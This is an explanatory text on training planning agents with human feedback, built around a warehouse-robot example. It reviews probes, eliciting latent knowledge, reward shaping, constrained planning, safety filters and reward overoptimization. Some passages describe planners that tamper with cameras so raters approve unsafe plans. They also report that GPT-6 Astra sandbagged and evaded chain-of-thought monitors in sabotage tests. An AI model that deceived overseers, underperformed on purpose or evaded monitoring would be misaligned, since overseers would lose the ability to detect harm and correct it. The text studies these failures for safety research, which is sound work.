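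A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so the team also edited the activations to try to make the network plan a longer route. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on ordinary hard levels, but edited the activations differently.

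| What the probe reads | Agent took the long route after editing, in Bush and colleagues' levels | Edit changed the action as intended, in hard levels |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent will go | 98.8% | 7.1% |
| Where the boxes will go | 80.6% | 49.3% |

The first column gives the results for the network's last layer, where random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. In the hard levels, edits often failed when they would have pushed a box into a dead end. The success rate for boxes rose to 82.5% when Taufeeque and colleagues counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. Both studies are therefore evidence that the plan for the boxes influences what the agent does. The box probe also predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

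The two teams disagree about whether the network compares plans. Bush and colleagues show cases where it seems to form a route and replace it when it proves unworkable, which they describe as a search forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw revisions, but found no sign that the network holds several plans at once or attaches a value to each. They conclude, with low confidence, that it improves a single plan without choosing among alternatives. If they are right, DRC is not a planning agent in the sense used here, and raters would have no competing rollouts to compare.

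A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), partly explains the mechanism. It found parts of the network's memory that each represent pushing a box in a particular direction. The connections between them encode how a push changes the box's position, which is part of a dynamics model that the network learned without being trained to produce one.

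In principle, a rater could judge the arrows as if they were a rollout. But both teams used probes only to study the network, and Sokoban is unusually easy to probe because each square of the board has a matching place in the network's memory. Researchers also have to decide in advance what to look for. A probe for the warehouse robot's route would show that the route passes through the packing area, but not whether the network had accounted for the people there.

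### A good picture of an empty vault

In Sokoban, researchers can check a probe's predictions against the moves the agent later makes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers what happens when people can't make such a check. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery.

1. A predictor receives camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
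2. People judge the predicted footage, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements.
3. A search procedure looks for the action sequence whose predicted footage scores best.

Anyone can watch the images from a simulated rollout, but many of the action sequences are too complicated to follow, so raters judge only by the footage. If the agent is supposed to protect a diamond, one sequence might replace it with a fake, or make the camera show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The raters approve because the footage looks right. The reward model learns from that approval, so the search will favour plans that produce good footage, whether or not they protect the diamond.

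The prediction that the camera will show a diamond is correct, so a button for flagging unrealistic rollouts would not help. In the warehouse, suppose raters watch predicted footage from a camera above the aisle, and the robot can spend one extra step pushing a trolley in front of the camera. This new route takes five steps and still brushes past the person. The raters see no contact, so the route keeps its full task reward of 10 − 5 = 5 and beats route B, which is worth 2. If they had seen the contact, the penalty of 6 would have reduced the route's value to −1.

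More cameras would make tampering harder. Christiano, Cotra and Xu doubt that this would work against a sufficiently capable planner, and they consider it unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. Developers could also refuse plans that nobody understands, as MONA's overseer would, but a competitor might accept the risk of using them.

### Asking the predictor what happened

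To predict footage of a fake diamond, the predictor must somehow represent the swap. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore propose adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers truthfully in harder ones.

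Training could produce a reporter that is either a direct translator, which converts the predictor's internal representation of the diamond into an answer, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage. Both give the same answers in the simple cases, so we can't tell them apart from the training data, and any mistakes in people's labels favour the human simulator. Only the direct translator reports a swap that people can't detect.

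The table gives the main proposals for getting a direct translator, with the counterexample that Christiano, Cotra and Xu found for each.

| Proposal | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool observers, and then labels what happened | The labels are correct even where an observer would be fooled | The reporter could simulate a more thorough observer, who still misses attacks based on facts that no person knows |
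| AI assistants help people understand more before they label | People can label more complicated cases | Teaching people all that the predictor has learned may take far more computation than training the predictor did |
| People adopt whatever picture of the world predicts best | Their knowledge would match the predictor's | That picture may contain nothing recognisable as a diamond |
| Training penalises complex reporters | Translating a few concepts should be simpler than simulating a person | If the predictor is very large, translation may be more complex |
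| Training penalises slow reporters | A translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed | Simulating a person may be fast enough for the training questions |
| Training penalises reliance on late stages of the prediction | The predictor should work out where the diamond is before it produces the footage | What people will believe may be settled before what actually happens |
| Training penalises answers that don't fit together across similar cases | A human simulator reports tampering only where people could notice it | A reporter could learn to keep its false answers consistent |

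In the counterexample about late stages, a thief first disables the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the thief controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft may not have happened yet. A reporter under pressure to answer early could learn to stop there and say the diamond is safe.

These counterexamples show that each proposal could fail, not that it probably would. Christiano, Cotra and Xu reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one plausible case where it fails, because they want methods that still work for systems much more capable than people. They are most hopeful about penalising slow reporters, perhaps with training questions hard enough that simulating a person takes a lot of computation. The report contains no experiments, so it doesn't show which kind of reporter ordinary training would produce.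 *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a page on the same problem by the research group EleutherAI, says the most common practical approach is still some form of asking the model what it thinks.

### How much does written reasoning reveal?

A language model produces its own written reasoning, or chain of thought, just as the system in the vault example produces the footage, and this reasoning may omit part of what determined the model's answer. A network can also form a plan without writing anything down, as the Sokoban networks do.

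OpenAI tests a narrower property called monitorability, which is whether someone reading the chain of thought can detect misbehaviour. Text that leaves out much of the computation can still reveal a bad plan, so good monitorability doesn't prove that the text is complete. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

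OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning encoded in ordinary text, which suggests that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

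According to OpenAI's system card, these findings come largely from tests in which the researchers told the model to evade monitoring. In the company's other tests, Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. The results therefore show that a chain of thought can omit a plan, but they are little evidence of how often this happens in normal use. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of checking models beyond reading their reasoning.

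Design changes could also move more of the planning out of the text. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run some of the same layers repeatedly before producing the next word, much as DRC does before each move. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less concerned about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

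Human feedback can add to the problem, because training against visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative without removing the unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and its post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes such grading as one of the clearest risks to monitorability. However, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains in its review of the post that automated graders had access to the chain of thought in some training runs for recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this access had not damaged monitorability.

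Human judgements of the steps in a written plan, like those people gave in the mathematics experiments, can improve the steps, but using them as a training reward may make the text less useful as evidence. In an agent like WebDreamer, a separate dynamics model writes the agent's predictions, so raters could score the predicted web pages while developers read the agent's own reasoning without using it in training.

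## Does the feedback constrain exploration or redirect it?

Suppose raters see everything that matters in a rollout and object to it. The planner must still choose a plan, so it picks another. The objection constrains the agent if no other benefit can make the planner choose the rejected plan. It only redirects the agent if a large enough benefit could still make the planner choose that plan, or if the planner picks a similar one instead. The answer depends on how the planner uses the objection when comparing plans, and on whether the question is about the agent's actions or its simulations.

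### Real and simulated exploration

Real exploration covers the states an agent visits in its environment, and simulated exploration covers those it visits only in rollouts. An unsafe state can hurt someone in the environment, but in a rollout it only uses computing time. Feedback can lead an agent to visit more unsafe states in rollouts and fewer in the environment. ReQueST deliberately generates rollouts with low predicted reward for raters to label, which means more simulated accidents. In the environment Rahtz and colleagues used, this kind of training involved far fewer real accidents than ordinary reinforcement learning.

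Suppose the warehouse planner runs five rounds of 100 candidates before each delivery, 90 of the first 100 pass close to the person, and every later round follows whichever route is ahead. Under the task reward, 490 of the 500 rollouts include contact. With a penalty of 6 on both A and C, only the 90 in the first round do. If the developers first compose 1,000 unsafe rollouts for raters, the running total of simulated contacts is higher than under the task reward alone for the first two deliveries and lower from the third. With the penalty, real contacts fall from one per delivery to none.

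The number of simulated accidents is therefore a poor measure of safety. A low number may mean that the planner avoids people, or that its dynamics model doesn't represent them.

Simulating accidents realistically may also require recordings of real ones. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, taught a robot arm to handle an open bag of sweets without spilling them. They trained the dynamics model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 of the arm spilling sweets on the table. It would be unacceptable to train a model this way if the accidents were collisions with warehouse staff.

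### Shaping that cancels itself out

Developers often add extra rewards to guide an agent's learning, but this practice, called reward shaping, can easily go wrong. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an experiment in which an agent received a reward for riding a simulated bicycle towards its goal and no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

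Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state a number called its potential, Φ, and adds the following to the reward for each step:

extra reward = γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose the developers turn the raters' objection into a potential of −6 for the places beside the person and 0 everywhere else. With γ at 1, route A loses 6 when the robot moves beside the person and gets 6 back when it moves on. The potentials in between cancel, so every complete route gains Φ(end) − Φ(start), which is 0 here. If the starting point had a potential of −1, every route would gain 1, and the order would still be A, C, B.

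Potential-based shaping can speed up learning, but it can't make the robot stop brushing past people. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of extra reward for transitions can change which policy is best. Feedback meant to change the agent's choice therefore can't be potential-based. Raters could accidentally produce something close to potential-based shaping if they marked the robot down for approaching a person and up by the same amount for moving away.

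The cancellation requires a complete route. As *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) explains, a rollout that stops after H steps keeps an extra

γ^H·Φ(last state) − Φ(start)

and the last state depends on the plan. Suppose the warehouse planner looks three steps ahead, and that routes A and C both have the robot beside the person at that point. The value estimates for the rest of the journey are still 9, 8 and 5 for A, C and B. Route A now scores −3 − 6 + 9 = 0, C scores −1 and B scores 2, so the planner chooses B. With a fourth step, A would reach the shelf, recover its 6 points and win again. The shaping acts as a penalty at one planning horizon and has no effect at another.

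Retraining the value estimate on the shaped reward removes this accident. Klassen's slides show that each state's new value is its old value minus its potential, so the estimate for route A rises from 9 to 15 and its total goes back to 6. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits a 2017 paper by Grześ with another correction, which adjusts the potential at the end of the episode.

The leftover term matters less in long episodes. In the navigation task of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), episodes last up to 324 steps with a discount of 0.99, so at most 4% of the largest potential remains at the time limit. When a planner simulates only three steps with the same discount, 97% remains.

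The same paper shows a side effect of the rule that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. Its agent has to cross a grid containing lava, and one version of the potential rises towards zero as the agent nears the goal. Halfway there, a safe step earns at most 0.12 in extra reward, while a step into the lava earns 0.5, because the episode ends and the potential jumps to zero. Over whole episodes, dying and reaching the goal earn the same extra reward, but a planner that looked only one step ahead might choose the lava.

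### How far a penalty reaches

Unlike a potential, a penalty for contact never pays the robot back. The table shows what the warehouse planner chooses under different rules.

| Rule | Route A | Route B | Route C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 6 | 2 | 5 | A |
| Potential-based shaping, complete routes | 6 | 2 | 5 | A |
| Penalty of 6 on A only | 0 | 2 | 5 | C |
| Penalty of 6 on A and C | 0 | 2 | −1 | B |
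| Penalty of 6 on A and C, each step costs 2 | −4 | −6 | −6 | A |
| Constraint on A only | removed | 2 | 5 | C |
| Constraint on A and C | removed | 2 | removed | B |
| Constraint on A and C, each step costs 2 | removed | −6 | removed | B |

If the reward model has learned to penalize going through a particular gap instead of contact with people, the penalty doesn't carry over to C, and the robot brushes past the same person somewhere else. A constraint that covers only A has the same problem.

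The penalty can also fail by being too small. Route B takes four more steps than route A, so if each step deducts c from the score, B scores higher only when the penalty for contact is above 4c. A penalty of 6 is enough while c is below 1.5. If the developers raised c to 2 on a busy day, the robot would go back to brushing past the person, although the raters had not changed their minds about contact.

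Whether this is a mistake depends on what the raters meant. If they would accept one brush against a sleeve to save eight points of delay, route A is the right choice. A constraint is appropriate only if they would refuse the trade however much delay it saved. Their answers don't show whether they would, because they compared A and B at only one value of the step cost.

### When a penalty can stand in for a constraint

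The standard mathematical framework for constraints is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the problem as that of a single controller with several objectives, such as minimising delays and losses while maximising throughput. The agent receives a reward and, separately, a cost, and has to

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ b

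where b is the most cost the designer will allow. Let each contact with a person cost 1. With b at 0, the agent may use only plans that it expects to involve no contact at all, so the limit works like the constraint in the table. A higher limit permits occasional contact. With b at 0.1, the robot does best by taking route A once in ten deliveries and route B otherwise, for an average reward of 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4.

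A common way to solve such problems is to turn the limit back into a penalty, by maximising

expected reward − λ·(expected cost − b)

and adjusting the weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, until the agent respects the limit. In the warehouse, a λ below 4 makes A the best route and a λ above 4 makes B the best. At exactly 4 they tie, so the planner could take A every time without losing anything. No fixed weight makes it take A once in ten deliveries. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a similar example with an agent that has to divide its time evenly among three states. When the weights are equal, every policy earns the same reward, including those that break the limits.

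Even when the best plan is a single route, there may be no penalty that selects it. For example, a route E might take seven steps, be worth 3, and have a 30% chance of contact. If the rule is to choose one route with at most a 30% chance of contact, E is the best. For a penalty p to select E, 3 − 0.3p has to exceed both 2, the value of B, and 6 − p, the value of A. No penalty does this, because p would have to be both below 3.3 and above 4.3. *Vulcan* (2018) gives a similar example, in which the planner switches from one action to another when the penalty passes 125 and never selects the best action that meets the risk limit.

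A penalty can still enforce complete avoidance if it is large enough. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large. In their analysis, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and pays C at every step from then on. Every unsafe action ranks below every safe one if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards for one step. H is the longest delay between the moment an accident becomes unavoidable and the accident itself. The proof compares two extremes. At best, an unsafe plan collects r_max for H steps and then pays C forever, and at worst a safe plan collects r_min forever.

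In the warehouse, each step earns a reward between −1 and 9. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and at most H = 3 steps between the point of no return and the collision, the penalty C must exceed 1.3 per step, or about 131 in total discounted reward. If H were 50, the total would be about 753. Subtracting 2 per step instead of 1, with H still at 3, would raise the total from 131 to about 231. The robot's developers would therefore have to recalculate the penalty whenever they changed the task reward. The formula also assumes that contact permanently ends the job.

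The result also requires accurate predictions. Thomas and colleagues extend it to a dynamics model that predicts several possible next states, if the true one is always among them, the agent assumes the worst, and at least one action has a good enough worst case. In their experiments they averaged over the predictions instead, because assuming the worst made the agent too cautious to explore. The algorithm they tested therefore lacks the guarantee, but on four simulated robots it had far fewer safety violations than several methods without a dynamics model. A program defined and detected the violations.

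*Safe Value Functions* (2021) warns that choosing an enormous penalty to be safe can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and recommends the smallest penalty that is large enough. *ROSARL* (2023) estimates such a penalty during training.

Other methods, such as *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), adjust the penalty according to how often the agent breaks the limit. When the deduction for each step rises to 2 in the warehouse, the robot returns to route A, the recorded contacts push the penalty up, and the robot switches to route B once the penalty passes 8. If the contacts are real, people get hurt while the penalty adjusts. Simulating them avoids this, but the penalty may settle too low because the dynamics model misses some contacts.

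*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) combines the two sources. It raises the predicted cost of a plan where the dynamics model is uncertain, then adjusts the size of this increase using the costs actually observed.

### What comparisons leave open

A constraint has to identify which plans are unacceptable. Comparisons can't do this because they determine only the differences between plans' scores. An algorithm that needs a zero point has to set it some other way. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires the scores to sum to zero.

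Centring the scores sets a zero that is unrelated to safety. Suppose raters compare only routes A and C, and the gap between them is 1. The centred scores are 0.5 for A and −0.5 for C, so a filter that accepts positive scores will let the robot brush past the person on route A. If raters instead compare only route B, worth 2, with the pointless ten-step detour, worth 0, the centred scores are 1 and −1, and the filter rejects the detour even though it is safe.

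*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) suggests asking, in general, whether what the data leave undetermined matters for the intended use. For example, choosing the best of several equally long plans doesn't require knowing the reward's zero point, but deciding whether that plan is good enough does.

Comparisons may also fail to show how much worse one plan is than another. In the warehouse calculation, a gap of 2 could be inferred because 12% of raters disagreed with the rest. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) describes an expert who ranks three paths through a grid: one that is good, one that enters a bad area, and one that enters a slightly worse area. The expert would rank them the same way if the last path were a disaster, so the paper adds margins to the Bradley-Terry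 model to record differences in importance.

In a related test in medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares clinicians' choices between two responses with their separate scores for harmlessness and accuracy, and argues that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. When a clinician prefers one response but scores the other higher on either criterion, the researchers reverse the preference before refitting the Bradley-Terry model. They could do this only because they had also collected absolute scores. Reversing these preferences makes the ranking safer, but the refitted model still has no threshold below which a response is unacceptable.

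A planning agent's constraint therefore needs absolute labels, such as the safe-or-unsafe answers that made DROPJ's car safer at some cost in return.

### When every rollout is bad

A planner that always executes its best rollout will act even if every rollout is unacceptable. Suppose a pallet blocks route B. With the penalty of 6, route A is worth 0 and route C is worth −1, so the robot takes route A and brushes past the person.

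Adding the option to wait may not help. Waiting one step subtracts 1 and delivers nothing, so it is worth −1, and the planner still prefers A, which is worth 0. The planner chooses waiting only if the penalty is above 7. A constraint on contact rules out A and C, leaving waiting as the only option.

If the list of candidate plans doesn't include waiting either, a constrained planner has nothing to choose from and needs a rule for that case. It also needs a way to reject bad plans that satisfy its constraints. For example, when each step carries a penalty of 2, the constrained robot delivers by route B for a net reward of −6 because it has no other plan available.

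Stopping is a convenient fallback for a slow robot in an aisle, but it isn't always safe. A drone can't switch off its motors in midair, and a robot that stops in front of a fire exit creates a new danger. The fallback also has to be available in time, since braking won't prevent a collision if the robot is already too close and moving too fast. The planner must therefore reject states from which no safe action remains, even if they look harmless.

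### SafeDreamer: ranking by cost when too few plans are safe

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost limit to a Dreamer-based agent. One version plans at every step with the cross-entropy method, estimating both the reward and the cost of each rollout. If enough rollouts stay below the cost limit, the planner discards the others and ranks the safe ones by reward. Otherwise, it ranks all the rollouts by cost alone, lowest first.

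The planner refits its proposal distribution to the top-ranked rollouts, so this rule changes where it searches as well as which rollouts it accepts. Suppose the first batch of warehouse routes contains only variations on A and C. A planner with a fixed penalty would refine A, which has the higher score. SafeDreamer's planner would favor the variations with the least contact and might eventually reach B. But if it never finds a safe route, it still executes one of those with the least contact, because it has no separate fallback.

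Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on simulated robots that had to reach a location or push a box while avoiding obstacles. On five tasks with camera images, one version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent with a dynamics model, at 94.3% lower safety cost. That version trains a policy on simulated rollouts, using a penalty that adjusts until the safety cost is low enough, and doesn't plan when it acts. SafeDreamer's best-known result therefore comes from an adaptive penalty, not from discarding plans.

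The planning version earned more reward than the trained policy among moving obstacles, perhaps because it could react to changes as they happened. But in the box-pushing task, it had trouble finding the best technique, which was to wedge the robot into a gap in the box. A simpler planner with access to the simulator still struggled to stay safe among the moving obstacles. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its short horizon and lack of an estimate of later costs. A correct dynamics model is therefore not enough to keep a planner safe if the harm comes after the rollout ends.

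The benchmark supplied all the costs. Human raters' labels could replace them, but would contain errors that the benchmark's costs did not.

### Latent safety filters

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy provide the missing fallback. Their latent safety filter checks each action that another controller proposes and takes over if the action would leave no safe way out. It works on the latent states of a learned dynamics model, so nobody has to write down a formula for spilling sweets. A classifier ℓ learns from images labelled safe or unsafe and gives a negative number to failures. A second function then looks ahead:

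V(state) = the smaller of ℓ(state) and the best V(next state) that any action can reach

Suppose ℓ is 1 when the warehouse robot isn't touching anyone and −1 when it is. If the robot is moving slowly one step from a person, braking keeps ℓ at 1, so V is 1. At high speed, every action ends in contact, so V is −1 even before the robot touches anyone. The filter uses only simulated rollouts to learn V and a safety policy that maximises it. When the predicted next state has a V below a small positive threshold, the filter replaces the proposed action with the safety policy's.

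In the first manipulation test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. A program labelled the failures. The controller was a Dreamer agent whose reward already included a penalty for fallen blocks. SQRL, the alternative filter, estimates the risk of failure and rejects actions whose estimated risk exceeds a chosen limit. Each row covers 50 attempts.

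| Method | Picked up the block safely | Knocked a block over | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer with a penalty | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

This is a fairly direct comparison between a penalty and a learned constraint. The researchers had tuned the penalty's weight, but the agent still sometimes lifted the block when doing so knocked over another. The filter reduced failures from 18 to 10 in 50 attempts, though the difference could be partly luck and one attempt in five was still unsafe. In one recorded sequence, the filter detected at step 14 that the red blocks would inevitably fall, and they finished falling at step 28.

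The team then labelled the recordings by hand and tested a filter on a real arm with the bag of sweets. They trained a poor controller on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it had never learned to avoid spills. The filter cut its spills from 11 to 4 in 15 attempts (63.6%), and three of those four lost less than 5% of the bag. A good controller lost a single sweet in 15 attempts with or without the filter, so the added caution did no visible harm.

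A filter can also exclude safe plans. When the team trained a dynamics model for a simulated car on recordings with no right turns, the filter classified states as hopeless if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. No rater asked for this restriction, which came from a gap in the training data.

Later work has dealt mainly with errors in these filters. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that the filter relies on futures the dynamics model predicts, which can be false in situations outside the model's training data. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a filter can distinguish only what the encoder has kept. If the latent state omits the person in the aisle, more safety labels will not make the filter stop for them.

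Switching abruptly between two controllers can also spoil the task. Nakamura, Bishop and Man (2025) study smoother corrections in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. They find that a value function trained only on the safety policy's behaviour is inaccurate for the actions the ordinary controller proposes, which are the ones the filter has to evaluate.

*AnySafe* (2025) gives people a more direct role by letting them supply an image of a situation to avoid. The filter adapts to the image while the robot is running, so a person could add a constraint without new training, as long as one picture conveys what is wrong. A picture of the robot touching someone in the first gap might not cover the same contact in the second.

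### The nearest strategy that nobody has penalised

The move from route A to route C is a small example of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called the nearest unblocked strategy. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a designer adds a penalty to exclude an AI system's top-ranked plan, and the next-best plan "may be a very similar thing" that just avoids the penalty. The argument also applies to constraints, because a rule that excludes one class of plans doesn't change the goal that made them attractive.

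A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. The commenter recounts that Eurisko found a nearby alternative several times after a change in the rules. This one example shows that the pattern can occur, but not how common it is.

When penalising one unsafe plan redirects the planner to another, raters can catch the new plan in simulation before the agent acts on it. Suppose raters penalise route A and the planner switches to route C. The developers show them a rollout of C, they penalise that too, and the planner moves on to B. The raters have now rejected two unsafe routes without the robot touching anyone. ReQueST automates this process by searching for rollouts with high predicted reward. If the search finds every bad plan that the planner would otherwise have chosen, the agent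 could commit almost no unsafe acts once it begins work.

The number of rounds of feedback needed depends mostly on how well the reward model generalises. Suppose 1,000 unsafe plans score higher than the best safe one, and each round removes a fixed share of those that remain. At 50% per round, about one is left after ten rounds. At 1% per round, about 904 are left after ten, and it takes almost 690 rounds to get down to one. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether an AI system could learn from enough human corrections to infer quite different ones. It also warns that the system could learn to manipulate the people who give the corrections.

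The pessimistic argument is strongest for plans that raters can't recognise as bad. For example, a plan that pushes a trolley in front of the camera keeps its full 5 points because raters can't see the contact. At first the planner doesn't choose this plan, since A scores higher. Once a penalty reduces A to 0 and C to −1, the trolley plan beats B by three points. Honest and accurate feedback on the visible plans has made the hidden one the best available. Further rounds of feedback won't correct this, because raters will approve the rollout every time they see it.

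The two views therefore rest on different assumptions about the bad plans that remain once the obvious ones are gone. If raters can recognise the remaining plans as bad and the reward model generalises, feedback before deployment removes them. If the remaining plans look good to raters, more feedback makes the agent more likely to choose one.

### Optimising hard against a learned reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured a related effect in language models. It used one reward model, the "gold standard", in place of human raters, and trained other reward models to imitate its judgements. When a language model was optimised against one of these imitations, its scores from both reward models rose at first, but eventually the gold-standard score fell while the imitation's kept rising. This happened under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which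 the language model writes n answers and the imitation picks the one it scores highest.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula that the earlier work found for reinforcement learning:

true reward = d·(α − β·ln d)

Here d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical distance. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. Beyond that, the optimised model is worse than the original. The 2024 paper found that the formula also fitted methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as a substitute for the true reward, so neither study measured human approval directly.

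Later researchers have confirmed the general shape and refined the details. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect. Developers therefore can't yet calculate how many more labels they would need to optimise twice as hard.

Random shooting picks the highest-scoring of many sampled plans, much as best-of-n sampling does with responses, so it is likely to have the same problem of selecting options that the reward model overrates. These errors can be harder to notice than errors in the dynamics model, which can alert developers because the agent ends up somewhere it did not predict. When the reward model is wrong, the plan may unfold exactly as predicted and still be one that people would reject.

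*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that a reward model can fit its training comparisons well and still fail because optimisation moves the agent towards answers that the comparisons did not cover, where the model's errors may be much larger. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses pessimism about rewards to guard against such errors in best-of-n sampling, as Sim-OPRL does for its final policy. It also cites earlier evidence that averaging several reward models reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

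Learned constraints are subject to the same pressure. Suppose a filter detects 99% of unsafe rollouts, and the planner simulates 100 unsafe routes that would each beat route B. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of those routes is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and the planner will then choose a missed route over B. With 1,000 such routes, at least one miss is almost certain. The filter of Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy was tested under easier conditions, because it checked one proposed action at a time from a controller that was not searching for plans the filter would accept.

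A second filter with the same accuracy would reduce the 63% to about 1%, but only if its errors were on different rollouts. Two filters trained on the same raters' labels would both miss whatever those raters had overlooked.
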